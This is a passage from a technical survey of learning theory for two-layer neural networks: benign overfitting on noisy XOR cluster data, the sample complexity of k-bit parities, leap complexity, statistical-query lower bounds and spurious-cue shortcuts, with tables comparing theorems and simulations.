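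For XOR, one of their methods uses a matrix like M̂ but with unequal weights. To find the axis (z₁ + z₂)/√2, it gives a point with label y the weight 1 − 1/(1 + cy), which is +0.39 in the positive class and −1.75 in the negative class. The negative weight is larger in magnitude because points of the negative class hardly spread along this axis, so one that lies far out along a candidate direction is strong evidence against that direction. A positive-class point far out along the candidate direction is only mild evidence in its favour, because the variance of the positive class along the true axis is 1.64, not much larger than the ordinary value of 1. The power method on M̂ uses this evidence less efficiently because the squared loss treats the two classes alike.

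The next table compares the two weightings for M̂, so the signs are the reverse of those in the Hessian. Each alignment is the limiting share of the leading eigenvector's squared length that lies along the axis, from the formulas of Montanari and Wang and of Defilippis and colleagues.

| n/d | Upper edge of the bulk of M̂ | Outlier of M̂ | Alignment, equal weights | Alignment, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
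| 2.7 | 1.39 | none | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Equal weights require about 19% more data at the threshold than the best weights, a small increase compared with the factors of 7 and 12 in the phase-retrieval experiments. With two-valued labels, only the ratio between the two weights matters. Changing the loss so that errors on the negative class count 4.5 times as much would give the best ratio for units with positive output weights. But units with negative output weights need to align with the other axis, which requires the reverse ratio, so no single ratio is best for both.

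The extremely short initial weights matter more than the choice of ratio. The component along the outlier starts smaller than the rest of w by a factor of about √d and catches up only through the gap between the outlier and the edge of the bulk. At n/d = 4 this gap is about 0.015. By the time the component catches up, the rest of w has grown by a factor of roughly d³⁷, so the approximation lasts that long only if the initial weights are shorter than d⁻³⁷. At n/d = 10 the gap is ten times as large, and the factor is about d^2.2. With weights of ordinary size, the unit would begin to fit noise before it found the axis. In phase retrieval, this early noise fitting raised the quadratic-like unit's threshold from 2.0 to 3.6, so a standard run on XOR may well need more than 2.93 samples per dimension.

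## When does a network that has memorised noisy XOR data still classify new points?

In the phase-retrieval experiments, a network first fitted accidental features of its sample, although every label was correct. If some labels are wrong, a network with enough capacity can fit those too. If it still predicts well on new points, this is called *benign overfitting*. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) calls overfitting benign if, as the problems in a sequence grow, the probability that the trained model fits every training label tends to one and its error on new data approaches the best possible value. Overfitting is harmful if a gap remains between that error and the best possible value.

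### Nearly private directions

In high dimensions, training can memorise a point's label, right or wrong, with little effect on how the network responds to other points. Take n = 200 points in d = 40,000 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Each point's noise vector has a squared length of about 40,000, while the inner product of two such vectors is typically about 200 in size. Suppose training adds c times one point's noise vector to a unit's weights. The unit's input then changes by about 40,000c on that point, but only by about 200c on any other.

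The stored labels still have some effect on new points. A new point overlaps slightly with all 200 directions, and the random contributions add up to about 2,800c, which is 7% of the effect on a training point. In general, this ratio is √(n/d). Overfitting is benign if the signal from the clusters is larger than the combined random contributions.

### A perfect fit with chance accuracy

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, gave the first proof of benign overfitting in neural network classification for classes that no linear classifier can separate. They flip a small constant fraction of the labels in the XOR mixture and run gradient descent on the full sample. Only the hidden weights of the ReLU network move. The output weights stay at ±1/√N. The noise has variance 1, so the squared length of a centre is the SNR r². Up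 to constants, the theorem requires:

- a separation of r² ≥ n^0.51 √d,
- a dimension of d ≥ n²r²,
- a width of N ≥ n^0.02,
- initial weights so small that the first step outweighs them.

With high probability, the network then classifies every training point as labelled, including those with flipped labels, from step 1 to step √n. Its error on new points, measured against the correct labels, is close to 50% after step 1. From a multiple of n^0.01 steps onwards, this error is exponentially small in n^0.99 r⁴/d.

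The first step fails on new points because it produces an almost linear classifier. Summed over many units, the output is approximately a positive multiple of Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the vector β̂ of the fourth section applied to x. Xu and colleagues ran simulations with n = 200, d = 40,000, 1,000 hidden units, 5% flipped labels and r² = 1,250. For these values, the sum has three parts:

| Part of the sum | Typical size | Present on new points? |
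|---|---|---|
| The point's own label times its squared length | 41,250 | No |
| Chance imbalance between opposite clusters | 12,500 | Yes |
| Overlap with the other points' noise | 2,900 | Yes |

The first part is usually large enough to reproduce any training label. On a new point, the imbalance term usually determines the prediction. Near μ, this term equals r² times the difference between the sum of the labels in the cluster at μ and the sum in the cluster at −μ. That difference is typically about 10 in size, because the random counts differ between clusters. Near −μ, the term has the opposite sign but the correct label is the same, so the network gets one of the two clusters right and the other wrong, an error of 50%.

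### From individual samples to cluster centres

The units move differently because each starts out active on a different random half of the sample. In the simulation, each cluster has about 50 training points. When the first step moves a unit with positive output weight slightly towards μ, the unit's component along μ becomes large enough to activate it on nearly all the points near μ, including those that did not activate it at the start. Near −μ, only the roughly 25 points whose noise the first step added to the unit's weights still activate it.

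Each later step therefore contains about 50 pushes towards μ and 25 away from it. This leaves a net of about 25 towards μ, compared with a chance imbalance of about 7 in the first step. Points near ν and −ν mostly have the other label and push the unit away whenever they activate it, so its component along ν stays small.

Xu and colleagues prove that the average overlap of such units with their centre grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Units with negative output weight also pick up a component along μ or −μ at the first step, but that component then grows more slowly, by a factor of about √(log n/n). The cluster centres eventually determine the output on new points. In the simulation, the units had gathered along the right axes by step 15. With a step size 10,000 times smaller, the random initial weights mattered for longer, and both the perfect fit and the rise in test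 accuracy came later.

The network keeps fitting a flipped label as long as the point's own contribution exceeds that of its cluster. These contributions are roughly d and nr²/8 per step, or about 40,000 and 31,000 in the simulation. With a much stronger signal, the cluster's contribution is larger. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Random Feature Amplification*, study similar clusters with r² of at least order d, and stop training early. They prove that the network then predicts the true label of every training point, including those with flipped labels. Its error on new labels exceeds the flip rate by at most a term of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension.

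In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, "perfect fit" means only that the outputs on the training points have the right signs. The step size is at most of order 1/(nd), so after √n steps these outputs are still at most of order n^(−1.5), and the loss has hardly moved from its initial value of log 2. In the simulation, the first step changes the output on a training point by only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The proof relies on the outputs being this small because that keeps the loss slopes nearly equal on all points, which prevents the flipped labels from gaining influence. What happens later in training is an open question in this setting.

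### A threshold for training to convergence

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, follow training until the loss is close to zero, but they simplify the data. Each input has two blocks of d numbers, called patches. One patch is exactly one of the four XOR centres, and the other is Gaussian noise orthogonal to the centres, with variance σ² per direction. The order of the patches is random, and each label is wrong with a small probability p. The network is convolutional, meaning that every hidden unit, or filter, applies the same d weights to both patches and adds the results. Training changes only these weights.

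On the SNR scale of the first section, r² is the squared length of a centre divided by σ². Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem assumes d ≥ n² and d ≥ nr². For such data it gives matching results:

- If nr⁴ is at least a constant times d, the error on new labels is at most p plus a term that is exponentially small in nr⁴/d.
- If nr⁴ is at most a constant times d, the error is at least p plus a positive constant.

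No classifier can have an error below p, so overfitting is benign in the first case and harmful in the second.

A short calculation shows where nr⁴/d comes from. Suppose training has raised the output on every training point to about L, mainly by memorising noise. Each noise vector has squared length σ²d, so the weights contain each of the n vectors with a coefficient of about L/(σ²d). On a new noise patch, these components produce a random output of about L√(n/d). The same updates also add the signal patches to the weights with the same coefficients. Signal patches from the same cluster are identical, so their contributions add up to an output of about Lnr²/d on a new point. The ratio of signal to residue is

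r²√(n/d),

which is the square root of nr⁴/d. The margin L cancels. Meng and colleagues accordingly prove that the signal and the memorised noise both grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer training does not move the threshold.

Experiments tested the scaling with 40 filters per class and 10% of labels flipped. For d = 200 and sample sizes from 4 to 598, the lines of equal test accuracy were straight in a plot of n against d/r⁴, as the theory predicts. Nearly all of these runs violate the condition d ≥ n², and some have more samples than dimensions. The scaling therefore seems to hold beyond the conditions of the proof, at least for this patch model.

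The theorem also holds when the angle θ between the two axes of centres is not 90 degrees, provided that cos θ is below ½. A second theorem covers almost parallel axes. It uses larger initial weights, so its conditions on the signal do not depend on n. It shows that, with N filters per class, overfitting is benign if r⁴(1 − cos θ)² is at least of order N²d and harmful if r⁴ is at most of order Nd, up to logarithmic factors. The outcome between these two conditions is unknown.

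### The results on one scale

The next table applies the conditions to n = 200 and d = 40,000, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. The numbers show only how the conditions scale.

| Result | Condition on r² | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, harmful | Below √(d/n) | Below 14 |
| Meng and colleagues, benign | From √(d/n) to d/n | 14 to 200 |
| Xu and colleagues, theorem | From n^0.51 √d to d/n² | None (2,980 exceeds 1) |
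| Xu and colleagues, simulation | – | 1,250 |
| Frei and colleagues, no memorisation | At least d | At least 40,000 |

The simulation by Xu and colleagues is far outside the range of their theorem. For 200 samples, the two conditions on r² can both hold only once d reaches about 3.6 × 10¹¹, where r² must be about 8.9 million. At that dimension, Meng and colleagues' threshold would be about 42,000.

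In general, the separation that Xu and colleagues require is larger by a factor of about n. Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in the published version of their paper that this condition also becomes stricter as the sample grows, while the other threshold falls. Much of the gap probably arises because Xu and colleagues' proof bounds the noise from n samples as if all contributions had the same sign. If the signs were independent, the total would be smaller by a factor of √n, and after the first step an r² well above √d, which is 200 here, should be enough for the imbalance to outweigh the noise. The r² in the simulation meets that weaker condition.

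### Removing the delay

Later work has focused on the late rise in test accuracy. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, reproduced it without flipped labels and with PyTorch's default initial weights. Their inputs have two signal coordinates of ±1 and 79,998 noise coordinates of ±0.05, which gives r² = 800. A network with 2,048 hidden units fitted 400 training points by the fifth pass through the data and began to generalise around the 80th.

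One remedy is to train a network with only three hidden units first. Without offsets, such a network can classify at most 75% of points correctly, because XOR needs four units. It reaches about that accuracy, and its weight vectors then point at three of the four cluster centres. A wide network is then trained on the three numbers w₁·x, w₂·x and w₃·x instead of the 80,000 original input coordinates. Xu, Ni and colleagues prove that one gradient step is then enough to fit all the training points and to make the test error approach zero as n grows.

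The proof assumes that the small network has found three different centres and that its remaining weights are small, as in the experiments. It also requires r² to be at least of order √(d/n) times a power of log n, which matches the threshold of Meng and colleagues up to the logarithmic factor. The procedure moves the wait to the small network, which made its own sudden jump only around the 100th pass but takes much less computation to train.

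*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) tests delayed generalisation on XOR clusters with the same separation formula as Xu, Wang and colleagues, r² = 6.25 d/n. Other recent work on benign overfitting covers problems other than XOR. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) extends the theory for linear classifiers to a much wider range of data distributions. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) finds a boundary between benign and harmful overfitting that again depends on the SNR and the sample size.

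### Why the thresholds do not transfer to a fixed SNR

The condition nr⁴ ≥ d has the same form as the threshold nr⁴ > 4d for spikes in the mixture's covariance. If the condition also applied at fixed r², networks could overfit benignly once n exceeded a multiple of d. The 2023 version of the paper by Meng and colleagues made this comparison informally, for a signal as strong as in random-sign XOR. Meng and colleagues (2024) state that their analysis does not cover this case because it requires d to be at least of order n², though they believe this requirement is only technical.

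Under that requirement, n is at most √d, so nr⁴ can reach d only if r² is at least d^(1/4). The separation must therefore grow with the dimension. At a fixed r², the theorem covers only samples so small that overfitting is harmful. The theorem of Xu, Wang and colleagues requires even faster growth, with r² above √d, which Braun and Imaizumi cite as a limitation.

Memorisation itself changes when n is proportional to d, because the residue of the stored labels is √(n/d) times the stored effect and no longer vanishes. At n = 4d the residue is twice the stored effect, so the training points no longer have usefully separate directions. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Frei and colleagues in which overfitting was less benign when the dimension was small relative to the sample size.

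The signal is also harder to find at a fixed SNR. In the patch model, no noise is added to the centre, so even a tiny overlap determines whether it activates a filter, and the push towards the centre is at full strength from the first step. With isotropic inputs, or with a fixed r² and noise in the same coordinates, each unit starts near the saddle described in the second section, where the push is weak. Neither theorem therefore shows whether a network can memorise flipped labels in isotropic XOR and still classify new points.

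## How does the difficulty change for longer parities and for targets with an easier part?

XOR on random signs is the two-bit case of *k-bit parity*, where the label is the product of k of the d coordinates, such as y = x₁x₂⋯x_k. (The minus sign in the earlier label only swaps the two classes.) The learner has to find out which k coordinates are in the product. Each extra coordinate removes the lowest-order signal remaining, so longer parities are much harder to learn. Adding a simpler term to the target can restore a signal.

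### Three bits leave no second-order signal

χ_S denotes the product of the coordinates in a set S. When the coordinates are random signs, the average of χ_S χ_S′ is 1 if the two sets are equal and 0 otherwise, because a coordinate that belongs to only one of them averages to zero. Any polynomial of degree below k is a sum of products of fewer than k coordinates, so it cannot correlate with a k-bit parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner that guesses a set of coordinates learns nothing from the accuracy of its guess until the whole set is right.

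For k = 3, both E[yx] and the label-weighted covariance E[y xxᵀ] are zero, so the covariance lacks the two spikes that reveal the relevant plane for XOR. When n is proportional to d, the eigenvalues of the sample version form only the bulk that random labels would produce.

The lowest-order statistic that differs from zero is now the average of y times a product of three coordinates, and there are d³ such averages. A spectral method can still use them. One version sums over all pairs of different samples i and j to form the d by d matrix

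(1/n²) Σ yᵢyⱼ [(xᵢ·xⱼ)² − d] xᵢxⱼᵀ.

The average of this matrix has an eigenvalue close to 2 along each of e₁, e₂ and e₃, and zero in all other directions. By a rough calculation, the noise eigenvalues are of order d^1.5/n, so three informative spikes emerge once n is of order d^1.5, or roughly 32,000 samples for d = 1,000. *The Generative Leap* (Damian et al.) proves the corresponding scaling for Gaussian inputs. When the label is the sign of a product of k ≥ 2 hidden features, a spectral method of this kind succeeds with about d^(k/2) samples, and algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data need at least that many.

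### Why each extra bit multiplies the cost by d

Gradient descent with fresh samples uses the same signal less efficiently. For a hidden unit with a smooth activation and weights of size 1/√d, the average gradient on w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃⋯w_k, the product of the other relevant weights, so its size is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 1,000, this is about 0.03 for XOR (k = 2), 0.001 for three-bit parity and 0.00003 for four-bit parity.

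Suppose each step uses one sample and has size η. After T steps the push has added about ηT d^(−(k−1)/2) to w₁, while sampling noise has moved it randomly by about η√T. For the weight to grow noticeably, the push must add about 1/√d, the weight's initial size, and the noise should add no more than that. These conditions are

ηT ≥ d^((k−2)/2) and η√T ≤ d^(−1/2).

Dividing the first by the second gives √T ≥ d^((k−1)/2), so T must be at least about d^(k−1). The number of samples is therefore of order d (up to logarithmic factors) for XOR, d² for three-bit parity and d³ for four-bit parity.

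If all k relevant weights have size s, then s grows at a rate proportional to s^(k−1). For XOR (k = 2), this growth is exponential, so going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes half the time needed to go from 0.01 to 1. For three-bit parity, going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 91% of the time needed to go from 0.01 to 1. Longer parities therefore produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

The ReLU networks without offsets that solved XOR cannot compute a three-bit parity, however wide they are. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output of such a network is a linear function plus a function that stays the same when x changes sign, and neither correlates with x₁x₂x₃. Adding offsets or choosing another activation removes this obstacle.

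### Leap complexity

Targets that mix products of different lengths need a finer measure of difficulty than the degree. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose the *leap*. For random-sign inputs, the target can be written as a sum of products of coordinates, added one at a time. Each product brings in some number of coordinates that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes it smallest.

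| Target | Order in which coordinates appear | Leap | Samples for SGD (conjectured) | Samples for kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | x₁, then x₂ | 1 | d | d² |
| x₁x₂ | both at once | 2 | d | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁, then x₂ and x₃ | 2 | d | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | all three at once | 3 | d² | d³ |

The fourth column omits logarithmic factors. It follows the main conjecture of Abbe and colleagues that fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric initial weights need about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of one-sample SGD. Each step takes at least d operations, so the total time is about d^max(leap, 2). The conjecture allows exceptions for special choices of the coefficients, because some leap-1 targets on random signs are known to take longer. Kernel methods need on the order of d^D samples for a target of degree D, whatever lower-degree terms it contains.

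On Gaussian inputs, the leap counts repeated factors, so z³ − 3z has leap 3 even though it depends on only one direction. The leap equals the information exponent when the target has one hidden direction. With several directions, the information exponent describes only the start of training, while the leap also covers the later stages. For example, x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ has information exponent 1 but leap 3.

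Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result than the conjecture. Their theorems cover Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with a smooth activation. The algorithm finishes training the hidden layer before it trains the output weights, and it projects the hidden weights after each step to keep them bounded. For a product of D distinct coordinates, the network reaches a small error after d^(D−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. If hidden-layer training stops earlier by a factor of a large enough power of log d, a narrow network cannot do noticeably better than predicting zero, whatever its output weights.

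They also trained both layers of a 300-unit network with ordinary SGD, using d = 100 and random-sign inputs. The target was x₁ plus the products of the first five, nine and fourteen coordinates. The error fell in four stages with plateaus between them, as the network learned the terms one at a time. The plateaus lasted roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

### What statistical queries rule out

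The *statistical query* model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, partly answers whether a better-designed network could avoid the scaling of order d^(k−1). A learner in this model chooses a bounded function of x and y and receives its average over the data distribution instead of individual samples. An adversary may choose the error in this average, up to τ. A gradient computed from n samples is similar to this noisy average, with τ of about 1/√n.

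Parities are hard in this model because they are uncorrelated with one another. The useful part of a query has the form yφ(x), and its average is the correlation between φ and the true parity. The squares of φ's correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. If the true parity is not among them, the adversary can return the answer that random labels would give. For d = 1,000 and k = 3 there are about 166 million parities, and with τ = 0.1 each query can rule out at most 100 of them, so the learner needs around 1.7 million queries.

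Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turn this argument into a trade-off for gradient descent. To succeed on every k-bit parity with a probability above δ, training must satisfy

(parameters) × (steps) × (1/τ²) > (δ/2) × (number of k-bit parities),

where about 1/τ² samples give gradients of precision τ. A network with ten hidden units and d = 1,000 has about 10,000 weights. For k = 3 and δ = ½, the number of steps times the number of samples must then exceed about 4,000. This constant is small, but the requirement grows like d² when the width stays fixed.

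Gaussian elimination is much faster on noiseless parities. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1 in both the inputs and the label, the label is the sum of the k relevant bits modulo 2. Each sample is then a linear equation in d unknowns that mark which coordinates belong to the parity. With 1,010 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the equations have a unique solution with probability about 99.9%, and solving them takes on the order of d³ operations for any k. The lower bound doesn't apply to this method because it uses exact individual labels instead of averages.

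This also makes elimination fragile. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that all 1,010 equations are correct is about 4 in 100,000, and elimination spreads each error by adding equations together. Barak and colleagues note that theorists believe finding a k-bit parity takes time of order d raised to a multiple of k, even with very little noise. The obstacle is computation, since about k log d samples contain enough information to identify the coordinates.

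### From noisy queries to actual SGD

The lower bound assumes adversarial noise in the gradients, but the noise in ordinary SGD comes from random sampling. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) stresses that the bound does not apply directly to ordinary gradient descent, even though the required adversarial error is exponentially small for parities. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon gave a counterexample in 2020, showing that SGD can learn parities on an artificial network designed to carry out Gaussian elimination as it trains.

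Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove a lower bound for SGD without added noise. With one fresh sample per step, each update changes a hidden unit's weight vector by a multiple of the input. If the average gradient is weak, these changes resemble a random walk. After T steps, the vector's length has grown by about √(Td), while its component along any one hidden direction has grown by about √T. The ratio of this component to the length stays near 1/√d, so the unit does not align with the hidden features until the average gradient has accumulated over enough steps.

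For Gaussian inputs and a target with information exponent k, this argument implies that training needs about d^max(k − 1, 1) samples. A product of p smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different hidden feature, has exponent p. Going from two features to three therefore raises the bound from order d to order d². The theorem also covers deep networks if the first layer is much narrower than d and rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. It assumes a small step size and the correlation loss, −y f(x), and its smoothness condition excludes the sign of a product.

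Other algorithms can still learn from fewer samples, such as the spectral method, which uses d^(k/2). Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing samples lowers the requirement for SGD to d^max(leap/2, 1). At d = 1,000, a three-bit parity would then need on the order of 32,000 samples instead of a million.

### Progress before the loss falls

Networks learn short parities in practice. Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations of simple networks with up to 30 input bits, parities of two to four bits and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh samples. In every combination, with at least one learning rate, the network solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 runs. For d input bits and a parity of k bits, the median number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a constant multiple of k. In most runs, accuracy stayed close to chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

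SGD does not seem to spend the plateau wandering randomly until it hits the right coordinates. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar amounts of time even when trained on different samples, so the initial weights affected training time more than the choice of samples did.

Barak and colleagues found that when a network learns a parity, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training rises steadily while the loss is still flat. This measure looks different when the network trains on random labels. The steady rise comes from a gap in the gradient, small in absolute size, between the relevant coordinates and the others. For a ReLU unit whose initial weights are all +1 or −1 and an even k, the average gradient is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) in the relevant coordinates and smaller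 by a factor of about d in the others. Training amplifies this difference until the relevant weights dominate.

Their proof for two-layer ReLU networks initialized this way requires batches of order d^k, up to logarithmic factors. At that batch size, the relevant coordinates can already be identified from the first gradient. The theorem does not cover the small-batch experiments, which were also limited to small problems. In those experiments, the number of steps grew faster for larger d than the initial trend suggested.

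### Width, data and luck

Extra hidden units brought diminishing returns in those fresh-sample experiments. Width matters more when the data set is limited. Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000, on fixed data sets of 100 to a million points. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer samples and took fewer steps. Some of them classified new points perfectly after training on far fewer than d^k samples.

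Their explanation is that hidden units act as parallel attempts. In the theory, each unit starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and all others equal to 0. The chance that these include all k relevant coordinates is about (s/d)^k. A unit with this luck only has to separate the relevant coordinates from the other s − k active ones, for which the signal requires about s^(k−1) samples instead of d^(k−1). For d = 1,000 and k = 4, leaving out constants:

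| Active weights per unit, s | Chance that a unit covers all four | Samples such a unit needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 |

The actual theorem covers even k and requires about d² times as many samples, a factor that Edelman and colleagues say a cut-off on small gradient entries would remove. Starting with few active weights also helped in the experiments, and two per unit worked best. This start favours the original coordinates, so it doesn't help if the hidden features are unknown combinations of them.

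Near the smallest workable sample size, networks fitted the training set long before they generalised, and in some narrower networks a moderately larger sample made success less likely. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* also reports tests on 16 tabular classification tasks. Large width and sparse initial weights tended to improve accuracy on these tasks, and networks with both sometimes outperformed tuned random forests, a standard method for tabular data.

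*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses a different measure of width, *effective width*, which counts hidden units with nearly identical outputs only once. It derives a lower bound on the effective width needed at the start of training from the number of possible parities. The required width is smaller when training uses more precise gradients or more steps. The bound reflects only the difficulty of finding the relevant coordinates, because once these are known, a number of tanh units proportional to k can represent the parity for any d.

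### Following only the sign of the gradient

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a different training rule can learn the parity from on the order of d^(k−1) random-sign samples. The two-layer network has activation z^k, fixed output weights of ±1 and initial hidden weights of ±1. Each step moves a hidden weight by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, unless the gradient's magnitude is below a threshold. A penalty also shrinks every hidden weight at each step.

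The average gradient is easy to calculate for the activation z^k. For a relevant coordinate, it is k! times the product of the unit's other relevant weights, up to sign, so it has constant size. For an irrelevant coordinate, it is zero, because the derivative of z^k has degree k − 1 and cannot correlate with a product of k + 1 coordinates. With a batch of size B, each entry has sampling noise of order √(d^(k−1)/B). Once B exceeds d^(k−1) by enough logarithmic factors, the threshold removes the irrelevant entries, and the penalty then shrinks those weights towards zero.

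The network needs a number of steps proportional to log d and a width that grows exponentially with k but does not depend on d. Each of the d^(k−1) samples supplies d gradient entries, for a total of d^k queries, which matches the statistical query bound up to logarithmic factors.

With the threshold, a batch of about d samples is enough for XOR, whereas an ordinary gradient step needs about d² to bring a unit's weights into the XOR plane. The ordinary step needs more because noise from all d coordinates adds up in the length of the weight vector, while the threshold is applied to each coordinate separately. The method relies on the relevant features being original coordinates, since rotating the data would spread the signal over many small entries. Glasgow's result for ordinary SGD does not have this restriction.

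Kou and colleagues compare this with a result by Taiji Suzuki and colleagues (2023), in which a noisy form of gradient descent learns any k-bit parity from a number of samples proportional to d. But the width and number of steps that method needs both grow exponentially with d, which makes the computation impractical.

### When an easier term helps

A *staircase* is a target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new coordinate. Its leap is 1 at any length. The network first learns x₁, which has a first-order signal. Once a unit has a large weight on x₁, its output depends strongly on x₁, so its gradient contains averages such as E[y x₁x₂], which is 1. This gives the unit's weight on x₂ a gradient term of constant size, and the network then learns x₃ in the same way.

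The shorter target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ shows how a missing spike can appear during training. At the start, its label-weighted covariance is zero, as for a pure three-bit parity. Once x₁ is available, the relevant matrix is

E[y x₁ xxᵀ] = I + e₂e₃ᵀ + e₃e₂ᵀ.

It has eigenvalue 2 along e₂ + e₃, 0 along e₂ − e₃, and 1 in every other direction. The remaining problem is XOR on x₂ and x₃. According to the conjecture, the total complexity falls from order d² to order d.

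For XOR itself, an added x₁ removes the saddle, as the second section showed, but saves at most logarithmic factors in the sample count.

An easier term doesn't help if it contains none of the missing coordinates. The target x₁ + x₂x₃ has leap 2, the same as x₂x₃ alone, because knowing x₁ doesn't make x₂ and x₃ any easier to find.

### A cue that copies the label

A shortcut can hinder learning. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model from the second section, a third coordinate x₃ agrees with the XOR label with probability 1 − λ. Because x₃ is a noisy copy of the label, rather than a factor of the harder product like the easy coordinate in a staircase, learning it provides no information about x₁ and x₂ that the label did not already contain.

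As the second section noted, the network in effect learns to output x₃ if λ is much smaller than 1/log d. The theorem covers a ReLU network like Glasgow's, trained on fresh batches somewhat larger than d. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer, with high probability the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on points where x₃ agrees with the label and at most d^(−C) on the others. Here C is a large constant.

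The cue's head start comes from a constant push on w₃ of size (½ − λ)|a|. For λ = 0.1 this is 0.4|a|, compared with an initial push of 0.4|a|/√d on the XOR signal. The proof follows the weights through three phases, with time again measured as the number of steps multiplied by η:

| Phase | Length, up to constants | Weight on x₃ | XOR signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | √(log d / d) | Takes the sign of the unit's output weight | Hardly changes |
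| Early growth | log log d | Grows exponentially and becomes dominant | Also grows exponentially, from a much smaller start |
| Saturation | log d / log log d + log(1/θ) | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly | Almost stops growing |

Here θ is the initial length of each weight vector. The XOR signal stalls in the last phase for two reasons. First, the network now classifies most points correctly with a growing margin γ, so the slope of the loss on those points shrinks like exp(−γ). Second, x₃ almost always determines whether a unit is active. As the fifth section explained, only points where x₁ and x₂ determine whether a ReLU unit is active move its weights towards the XOR directions, and these points become exponentially rare.

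The condition on λ comes from the points where the cue is wrong. They push the weight on x₃ down, and the net growth rate of this weight is approximately

1 − λ − 1/(1 + exp(−γ)).

The growth rate reaches zero at the margin γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), where the network's confidence in x₃ equals the cue's actual reliability. In the theorem, γ is of order log log d by the end of the run, so the growth rate stays positive until then only if λ is smaller than about 1/log d.

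With a constant λ, the weight on x₃ stops growing at a finite size and may shrink again, which gives XOR another chance. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate what happens next in a simplified model of one unit that ignores the effect of the XOR signal on the margins. The signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and eventually overtakes the cue. If it starts at a length of 0.01, the formula gives:

| λ | Growth rate of the XOR signal | Time until it overtakes the cue |
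|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | about 400 |

A more reliable cue thus delays XOR because fewer points contradict the cue. However, the model must be wrong when λ is close to ½. Because x₃ is almost uninformative there, XOR should grow at its usual rate of about 0.4, but the formula's rate tends to zero. This error comes from assuming that the unit's output weight is tied to its weight on x₃.

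The simulations mentioned in the second section agree with the overall pattern. The units that switched to XOR did so around step 500, or time 25 at the step size of 0.05. In networks with 50 units, the minority points had strongly negative margins when λ was small, but the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly when λ was larger.

The split between units that learn XOR and units that keep the cue matters for methods that try to remove shortcuts from trained networks. One such method, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps the hidden layers and retrains only the output weights, so it needs units that have learned the true signal. The simulations suggest that such units exist when λ is large enough, but under the conditions of the theorem there would be none.
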